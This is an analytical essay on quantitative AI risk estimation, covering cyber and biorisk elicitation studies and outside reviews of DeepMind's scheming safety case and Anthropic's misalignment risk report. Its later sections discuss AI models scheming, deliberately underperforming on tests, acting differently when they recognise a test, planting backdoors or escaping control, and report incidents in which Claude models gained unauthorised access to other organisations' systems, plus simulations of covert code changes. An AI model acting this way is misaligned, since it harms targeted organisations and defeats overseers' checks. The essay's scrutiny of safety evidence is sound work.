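| Probability before testing | 60% | 40% |
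| Attacker breaks in | 10% | 30% |
| Attacker does damage once inside | 20% | 50% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 2% | 15% |

With 500 attempts a year and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $2 million a year if the AI can't solve the hardest tasks and $15 million if it can. Before anyone tests the AI, the expected harm is the weighted average, $7.2 million.

An analyst could instead average each stage separately, which gives an 18% chance of breaking in and a 32% chance of doing damage. Multiplying these chances together and by the size of the loss gives an expected loss of $5.8 million, which is about a fifth too low because the same AI helps with both stages. The network accounts for this common cause with an arrow from the AI's ability to each stage.

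Experts provide ranges, so the sixth step draws one value for each quantity, works out the annual harm, and repeats this thousands of times. Three draws for the more capable AI might look like this:

| Attempts | Breaks in | Does damage | Damage per success | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20% | 40% | $100,000 | $2.4 million |
| 500 | 30% | 50% | $200,000 | $15 million |
| 900 | 40% | 60% | $500,000 | $108 million |

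The middle result is still $15 million, but the average is $42 million, and most of it comes from the last draw. Expected harm therefore depends heavily on the experts' upper limits, for which they probably have the least evidence.

Murray and colleagues take all the values in a draw from the same expert, so a draw from an expert who is alarmed about every factor has alarming values throughout. Their network has no arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers, although an easier crime will probably attract more criminals. If attempts doubled because the AI made success more likely, the $15 million would become $30 million.

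### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios and measured harm in dollars.

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion; selling stolen log-in details |
| Organised criminal group | Knocking a service offline; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large one |
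| Highly capable institution | Sabotage of a small electricity utility; sabotage of a large one |
| The most capable states | Espionage |

The study used two benchmarks as indicators: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. It compared a world without AI to worlds with two levels of AI ability: the best performance on each benchmark in October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task.

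Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing the roles of five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud. The hypothetical AI raised it considerably further. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the hypothetical case is probably more relevant now. The effect was not consistently larger for weak or strong attackers. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Within an attack, AI helped most with getting into the target's systems, running malicious code and causing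 the final disruption.

Invoice fraud depends on deceiving an employee, which neither benchmark measures, so the estimator had to guess an AI's skill at deception from its skill at hacking puzzles.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The AI estimator reasoned that the tools of 2025 would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that it often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average by itself. Their formula for the mean of a quantity with lowest value $a$, most likely value $m$ and highest value $b$ is

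$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the most likely number of attackers in the baseline is 10, with a range from 5 to 100. The mean is about 24. If the estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12, but gives a range of 9 to 16, the mean falls to about 12. Expected harm would roughly halve even though the estimator thinks AI will attract more attackers. At least part of AI's apparent benefit to espionage victims may therefore come from how the estimator expressed uncertainty.

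Uncertainty grew with the AI's ability in almost every scenario. All four factors contributed to it about equally, so a single study could not narrow the range much. A single study could have helped more in the hospital, where most of the uncertainty came from what happened after doctors missed an error. The human experts' distribution for ransomware was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the results.

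The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, as if no safeguard worked, and that defenders don't improve, which probably makes the estimates too high. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and don't model extreme losses separately, which probably makes the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think that comparisons between risks can help set priorities. That seems right for broad patterns, but some comparisons may be unreliable, such as the fall in espionage, which may be an artefact.

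GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti (2026), considers an AI that could help attackers build worms that destroy data. The experts' median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold with such an AI, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample of experts was small, and they disagreed about which safeguards or release policies would reduce the risk most.

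A safety case that considers only single disasters would also leave out some of the harm. For example, a limit on events with 1,000 deaths would not cover a million small invoice frauds. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that cybercrime causes harm through many separate incidents, whereas companies' safety frameworks typically focus on large individual events.

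### Disagreement among the estimators

SaferAI had tested the elicitation step in an earlier pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group manages to create and deploy malware, which is one stage of an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the models available at the time, and 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks in the study.

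The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each of five tasks. Some left early and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question, so only five people's answers remained for the harder tasks. For the fourth task, they gave these probabilities:

| | First estimates | Estimates after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

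The average estimate after discussion was 48%, which neither group believed. Discussion nearly removed the disagreement within each group but widened the gap between the groups from 18 percentage points to 25. The expert who raised their estimate from 40% to 55% might well have lowered it in the other group.

The two groups disagreed about transfer. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development is messy and few criminals know how to use AI well. With other factors unchanged, expected damage would be 2.3 times the baseline on Group A's estimate and 1.3 times on Group B's. Another benchmark of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic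 task with and without AI.

Using an AI as the estimator saves weeks of work, but nobody has shown that its answers are accurate. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per success, were as much as 70% lower. These factors are multiplied together, so if three were each half the human estimate, the total would be an eighth. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI's.

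Murray and colleagues describe the AI estimator as more pessimistic than the human experts, meaning that it expected AI to be less useful to attackers. Its risk estimates were therefore lower, and a safety case that relied on them would look stronger.

They also checked whether the estimator gave similar answers when two benchmarks measured similar abilities. Its estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This consistency does not show that the estimates are accurate, since an estimator that answered 30% to every question would be even more consistent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, also warn of circularity, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the ones being assessed. They think more capable estimators might recognize the purpose of the questions and give biased or strategic answers.

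### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

For biological risks, analysts have asked people to estimate the final outcome directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident, and how that chance would change if AI models reached certain levels of ability.

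The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the median expert's baseline as 0.3% a year. The estimate rises to 1.5% if AI has several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths rise from 300 to 1,500 a year, and the true expectation would be higher because some epidemics would kill far more.

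Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for one AI system was a one in ten million chance per year of an event with 1,000 deaths. The median expert's forecast of a 1.2 percentage point increase in risk is 120,000 times that limit. The comparison is rough because the forecast covers all AI models together, but if a hundred systems shared the extra risk equally, each would still be at 1,200 times the limit.

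The increase is also not a measured effect of AI. A world in which AI matches top virologists probably has other new biological tools too, and the experts may have factored those in. Waiting to see who is right would take far too long. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take almost 250 years without one to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

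Researchers can test some of the earlier links much sooner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

The result is good evidence that those models could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It also suggests that a model's good test score doesn't show it will help people in practice, as was the case with people who asked chatbots about their symptoms.

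But a trial can fail to find a significant difference even when AI has a real effect. If AI doubled the true success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 76 people in each group would have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. A small average effect could also hide a large one for the few people with the most talent or persistence, whom biosecurity analysts worry about most.

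The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. By the time Hong and colleagues published, the models they had tested were more than six months old, and today's are much more capable. A developer who cited the trial in a safety case for a new model would have to assume that novices get no more help from it than from the old ones, which is hard to defend without another trial. The new models' greater capability doesn't prove that they are dangerous, however, because the trial gives a reason to doubt that higher test scores lead to better laboratory work. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists.

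Forecasters had tried to predict the trial's results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters (generalists with unusually good forecasting records) were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this may be partly because they had seen each other's forecasts by then. The two groups of cybersecurity experts had shown that discussion alone can produce agreement.

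The forecasters also expected that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold improvement in novices' success, the likelihood of an outbreak would double. One simple reading is that about a quarter of the risk grows in proportion to novices' laboratory skill, since $0.75 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2$. The rest would depend on other things, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak or how often trained scientists have accidents.

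### Numbers and false precision

Goemans and colleagues left a numerical limit out of their cyber template because it would imply too much precision. Many of the 22 experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised had a similar concern about complicated risk models. If the data are poor, adding detail to a model may only make its answer look more accurate.

Errors compound quickly when an estimate multiplies several uncertain factors. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates one company's yearly legal liability by multiplying about 3.2 million queries a year by three small rates (1%, 1% and 0.1%) and a typical award of about $32,000 in damages. The result is about $10,000. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $40 to $2.4 million. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent,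 but that is often a poor assumption. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. A calculation with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related in this way, and estimating those relationships would add more guesses.

Checking the total against real events is difficult even for cybercrime. Victims often hide attacks, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, there will also be fewer attacks without AI to compare against.

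These are serious problems, but avoiding numbers doesn't solve them. Two people can agree that a risk is "low", the word Anthropic has used in its risk reports, when one means one in a hundred and the other means one in a million. Writing down their figures would reveal the disagreement. In the pilot, the figures of 33% and 60% led directly to the question of whether puzzles resemble real malware development, which an uplift study could help answer.

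The nuclear industry had a similar debate over the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large attempt to calculate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from fault trees and event trees. Critics attacked its probabilities, with some justification. But the study also found that much of the risk came from combinations of small failures, like those that began the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, whereas regulators had concentrated on a single huge accident.

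*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares five industries, including nuclear power, and finds that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because they can't derive a model's behaviour from its design. An error in an estimated probability therefore matters more for an AI model than for a reactor inside a containment building.

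Touzet and colleagues want risk models to provide evidence for safety cases. It is easier to use these models to show that a risk is too high than to show that it is acceptable, which is what a safety case must do. A model of nine scenarios leaves out every other kind of attack, so even if its estimates are right, their total is a lower bound on the risk. If that total exceeds the acceptable limit, the developer has a strong reason not to release the AI, because the missing scenarios can only add to the risk. If the total is below the limit, the developer has shown very little, because the missing scenarios might exceed the limit on their own.

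For that, the developer would need an upper bound that allows for scenarios nobody has thought of, and some reason to trust the people who set it. The biology forecasts suggest one way to find such people. The developer could ask its experts to predict the result of each uplift study beforehand, then publish their scores and give more weight to those who did well. Good scores would be better evidence than a job title that an expert can judge how often a skilled attacker will decide to act, but they would not be proof.

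## Two developers' safety arguments under outside review

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published an argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own, and outsiders have reviewed both arguments. Neither company had past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. DeepMind argued that its model lacked abilities needed to cause severe harm. Anthropic listed the ways a model might be misaligned, meaning roughly that it reasons or acts in ways a reasonable person would object to, and judged how much harm to expect from each.

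### DeepMind's two necessary abilities

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their safety case in 2025. It concerns scheming, and its top-level claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. As Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument has two branches:

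- To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in training or in use. If $H$ stands for the ability to cause severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for situational awareness, the argument is

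$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The logic is valid, and the second branch has some redundancy. If there were a 10% chance that the stealth tests missed a real ability and an independent 10% chance that the awareness tests did, the chance that Gemini had both abilities would be only 1%. But a model that deliberately did badly in tests could spoil both sets of results, and the reviewers found no proof that Gemini had not deliberately done badly.

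The first branch has no such backup. If an AI can cause severe harm without having both abilities, then proving that Gemini lacks one of them doesn't show that it is safe, however good the tests are.

DeepMind chose this route so that it would not have to prove that Gemini's aims were harmless, which is much harder than testing what a model can do.

### Great damage without any stealth

DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. This inference depends on the claim that humans "subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm".

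DeepMind said it supported that claim with threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found no formal threat model, case study or worked example in the paper, only a short paragraph containing the analogy. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited work by Ajeya Cotra and by Ngo and colleagues as expert consensus. The reviewers concluded that these sources support the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but don't show that severe harm is impossible below the "basic" level.

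The reviewers then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth and reached a system where it could do great damage.

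These accidents are relevant to scheming because DeepMind bases its premise about AI on a claim about humans, and the accidents count against that claim. If an honest employee can do $2 billion of damage with one update, a dishonest employee with the same access could presumably do something similar without being exceptionally good at deception.

How much the examples weaken the premise depends on what "severe harm" means, which the safety case does not define. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's outage meets this threshold, but Knight Capital's losses fall well short, and neither event clearly harmed humanity as a whole.

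DeepMind could therefore defend the premise by restricting it to much larger harms, but the safety case would then offer no assurance against a model causing an outage like CrowdStrike's. DeepMind could also weaken "cannot" to "very rarely do", since companies deploy huge numbers of changes and few end in disaster. That claim is more plausible, but it requires an estimate of how often changes end in disaster. The estimate would have to be based on changes made by AI models, which may differ from those made by humans.

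DeepMind's safety case is also unclear about what access Gemini would have. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. A model that drafts experiments for researchers has far fewer opportunities to cause a global outage than one that edits Chrome's code. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant to include harm that Gemini causes by mistake, and they think mistakes alone could cause severe harm.

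### How much a test result favours a claim

The second branch of DeepMind's argument relies on tests in which Gemini mostly did badly. To judge such evidence, the reviewers asked whether the result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For evidence $E$ and claim $C$, the comparison is a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

As a made-up example, suppose a model without top human-level stealth would fail a set of stealth tests 95% of the time, while a model with it would fail 10% of the time. Failure is then 9.5 times as likely for a model without the ability, so after seeing a failure, someone who started out 50% confident that the model lacks the ability should be about 90% confident. Now suppose the deployed system has tools and a memory that the tests left out, so a system with the ability in deployment would fail the tests 60% of the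 time. Failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a system without the ability, and the same test result supports only about 61% confidence.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues broke this comparison into three questions: whether the tasks reasonably represent the ability, whether the results robustly show that the model performs badly on them, and whether those results transfer to deployment. They rated the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

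| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

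The safety case needs one of the two claims about deployment, and the tests support both only weakly. The reviewers found that a model with one of the two abilities could plausibly have produced similar results, but they did not find that Gemini had either ability.

The review team chose not to publish likelihood ratios. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlap, so multiplying their ratios would count some evidence twice. A company that put a precise likelihood ratio in a safety case would deserve some suspicion. The two team members who did this part of the review found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful to them.

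### Building the opposite argument

The reviewers built three counter-cases against DeepMind's safety case. A counter-case combines doubts and evidence into a separate argument that the original case does not justify its conclusion, whereas a defeater attacks one step of an argument.

One counter-case concerns weaknesses in the tests. Gemini may have underperformed on purpose, the awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. DeepMind also did not specify which tools, memory and safeguards the tested system included. The reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone can never provide enough assurance for a decision with such high stakes.

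Another counter-case concerns oversight, which the paper does not describe in practical terms. The reviewers think human employees are a poor guide to AI systems, which can work much faster and produce more than people can realistically check.

The remaining counter-case is about the organisation. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine never rely on product testing alone, and also want evidence about how a company designs, checks and changes its products. Feakins and colleagues made a similar criticism of frontier safety cases generally. This counter-case is harder for DeepMind to answer with more tests, because a better test of Gemini would not show who could stop a bad deployment.

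A successful counter-case shows that an argument is inadequate, not that the system is dangerous. The reviewers followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's recommendation and set out to show that Gemini was unsafe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. This is a good way to find gaps, but a determined critic can find one in almost any argument, so somebody still has to decide which gaps matter.

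The reviewers call DeepMind's paper unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its own weaknesses, and they commend the company for releasing the tests. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper. They attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind.

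Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft at the end. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing hazard analysis before continuing. They had to do much of that analysis themselves, though this helped them understand the system better and reduced the risk of adopting DeepMind's assumptions.

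Even a sound version of the argument would stop holding once models gained the abilities it assumes they lack. Developers want models to be situationally aware, because a model that understands its circumstances is more useful. The reviewers point out that DeepMind will therefore be working to create some of those abilities. They want the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

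### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. It covers models up to 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable system called Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. The section considers eight pathways to catastrophe, and Anthropic's case does not rest on a single premise about what severe harm requires.

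| What the AI would undermine | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Holding back effort broadly; undermining particular projects |
| Future models | Leaving backdoors in code; poisoning training data |
| Anthropic's control of the model | Escaping and operating independently; running without authorisation inside the company |
| Other institutions | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

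The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threat model excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. This argument would therefore also not cover an outage like CrowdStrike's if Claude caused it by accident. Narrowing the claim this way is legitimate, but it means "low risk" here refers only to harm from misalignment.

Anthropic defines a computation inside the model as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave). By this definition, a model can be misaligned even if its output looks fine.

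The argument then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would occur across a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect it to show up in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would occur in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Either unknown kind counts only if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

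For each kind $k$, the risk is a product of three factors, and the total for the eight pathways is their sum:

$$R = \sum_k P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that the misalignment exists, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic supports these factors with qualitative claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Prevention |
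|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm | (see left) | Likely |

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can estimate the factors. Made-up numbers can illustrate how the sum behaves. "Harm" here means the chance of a catastrophe if the misalignment exists and nobody intervenes.

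| Kind of misalignment | $P$ | $H$ | $U$ | Catastrophes expected per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 2 |
| Unknown pervasive | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 50% | 50 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 10 |
| **Total** | | | | **62** |

In this example, about 80% of the risk comes from pervasive misalignment that nobody has seen, and about 3% from the misalignment that certainly exists. If the chance of pervasive misalignment were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the total would be eight times as high. Better measurement of the misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about would barely change the result.

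$U$ is also easy to misjudge because it is a share of harm, not of incidents. If a company prevented 99 out of 100 incidents but the remaining one accounted for half the potential damage, $U$ would be 50%. A record of preventing small incidents could therefore make $U$ look much lower than it is.

### From observed misbehaviour to "expected harm is low"

Anthropic had to explain misbehaviour in both simulations and real incidents. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found models from across the industry covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models that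 they were in a simulation without internet access, but had then connected them to the open internet by mistake. The models were running without the safeguards that come with the released versions.

Since such behaviour exists, $P$ is high for known misalignment, and a low risk has to come from $H$ and $U$. The argument for a low $H$ goes roughly as follows:

1. The models misbehaved while trying to complete the task they had been given.
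2. Anthropic has seen no sign that they were secretly working towards other goals.
3. The eight pathways mostly require a model to work against its developers, often for a long time.
4. The misbehaviour seen so far is therefore unlikely to end in a catastrophe along one of these pathways.

For a low $U$, Anthropic argues that a serious attempt would usually leave several chances to notice it and respond.

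The argument is weakest where it infers the size of the harm from the model's motive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with those traits can do damage without a hidden goal. How much damage it does depends largely on its task and what it can access, just as the scale of CrowdStrike's outage depended on which computers received the faulty update.

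Anthropic had recognised part of this problem a year earlier. In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) claimed strong reassurance about harm that would require a model to act reliably and avoid detection for a long time, but less about harm from one-off actions. The four intrusions are closer to one-off actions, so they do little to undermine the reassurance about long, careful plots. For the same reason, the absence of such plots does little to prevent another intrusion.

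How a company classifies an incident also affects the calculation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who points to a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The incidents don't enter the misalignment formula if they are purely configuration errors, but they are evidence about $P$ and $H$ if they also show a willingness to do harm.

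The evidence was also incomplete when Anthropic published the Risk Report. Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts of the attacks that Mythos 5 attempted in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, and was still planning to do so on 9 September. Järviniemi and colleagues found invalid reasons in the model's reasoning, which makes "it thought it was an exercise" a weaker ground for expecting little harm.

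### What follows from having seen nothing

For the two unknown kinds of misalignment, Anthropic relies heavily on not having found them. This can be good evidence, but only if a search would probably have found the problem. Suppose the prior probability that a problem exists is $p$, and a search would find it with probability $d$ if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

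With a prior probability of 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the search would find the problem | Probability that it exists after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Anthropic's first claim, that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", is in effect a claim that $d$ is high. If a model can't hide its reasoning and actions well, staff would probably have noticed serious misalignment. Anthropic supports the first claim with tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. It accepts that several of its later claims would fail if this one were false.

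This part of the case closely resembles DeepMind's and has the same weakness. The evidence that models are bad at hiding things comes largely from tests, and Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert abilities might behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this possibility among the section's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

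The search for cybersecurity incidents provides rare practical evidence about $d$. Anthropic first examined roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and in July it reported three intrusions. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth intrusion, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

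This makes many more intrusions of the same kind unlikely, but it is hard to say how unlikely. The search found all four known incidents, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a search that finds only 47% of such incidents, since $0.47^4$ is about 5%. The four are also a favourable sample, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A scan for internet access provides little evidence about misconduct that doesn't need it, such as quietly holding back effort on safety research.

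For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic offers four lines of argument, each with its own rating:

- Experience with earlier models makes it unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave make it somewhat unlikely.
- An examination of how the company trained the current models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Anthropic's assessment of the current models' alignment makes it unlikely.

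Anthropic believes that its arguments together make misalignment very unlikely. That is reasonable if the arguments are largely independent. Suppose the probability starts at 20% and each argument cuts the odds to a third. Four independent arguments would reduce the probability to 0.3%, but four versions of the same argument would reduce it only to 7.7%. Anthropic's arguments probably fall between these two cases, because those from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both depend on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed a misaligned model.

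Training can also make the alignment assessment weaker evidence. If a company knows what the assessment measures, it may gradually produce models that do well on it without being better aligned elsewhere. Mowshowitz notes that the same concern also appears in Claude's review of the risk assessment, which Anthropic commissioned and published. Publishing an unfavourable comment is good practice, but a model from the same family is hardly an independent reviewer.

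The claim that harm from pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be prevented is weaker still. Mowshowitz points out that such misalignment would already have escaped notice in training and testing, which should lower confidence that the company would catch its effects later. In the formula, evidence that $P$ was higher than expected would also be evidence that $U$ was higher than expected.

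He also doubts that the eight pathways are enough. Anthropic wrote the list and designed its precautions with it in mind, so success on these eight is weaker evidence that the precautions would work on a ninth. The list would be a fair test if someone else had drawn it up after the company had put the precautions in place. The same problem arises when the maker of a note-writing assistant tunes it on the test consultations.

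### METR's agreement and its reasons

Anthropic concluded that its claims made the risk from the eight pathways very low, but rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. The February rating had been "very low", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. Raising the rating was the cautious choice, but it also shows that the rating depends only loosely on the calculation, because the formula does not specify how much uncertainty justifies moving up one level.

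METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

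METR agreed that the formula's total is small but didn't accept all of Anthropic's reasons. Limited capabilities reduce $H$, because a misaligned model that can't carry out a pathway does little catastrophic harm. The argument for low $P$ relies on alignment training and on tests to detect failures, and the argument for low $U$ relies on safeguards. If METR is right, Anthropic's case currently depends on much the same thing as DeepMind's, the limits of what the models can do.

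If a company had shown that its models were well aligned, that might give some assurance about a more capable model trained in the same way, but assurance based on what models are unable to do shrinks with each new model. The "low" rating applies to the models of July 2026, and extending it to later ones would require new evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who read only the developer's document can find bad reasoning in it but cannot easily find facts that the developer left out.

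METR (2026) had earlier reached a similar verdict on the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

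That last reason also relies on an absence of evidence. The inference is fairly strong here, because companies would have good reasons to announce that a model had automated a whole field of research, and many people would notice. It would be much weaker for a model quietly doing poor work on safety research, because nobody would announce that.

A safety case is supposed to let other people follow the developer's reasoning. A reviewer's agreement with the conclusion has some value even when the argument for it is poor, particularly if the reviewer has separate evidence. But if the rating is right for reasons the developer did not establish, the developer may not notice when those reasons stop applying.

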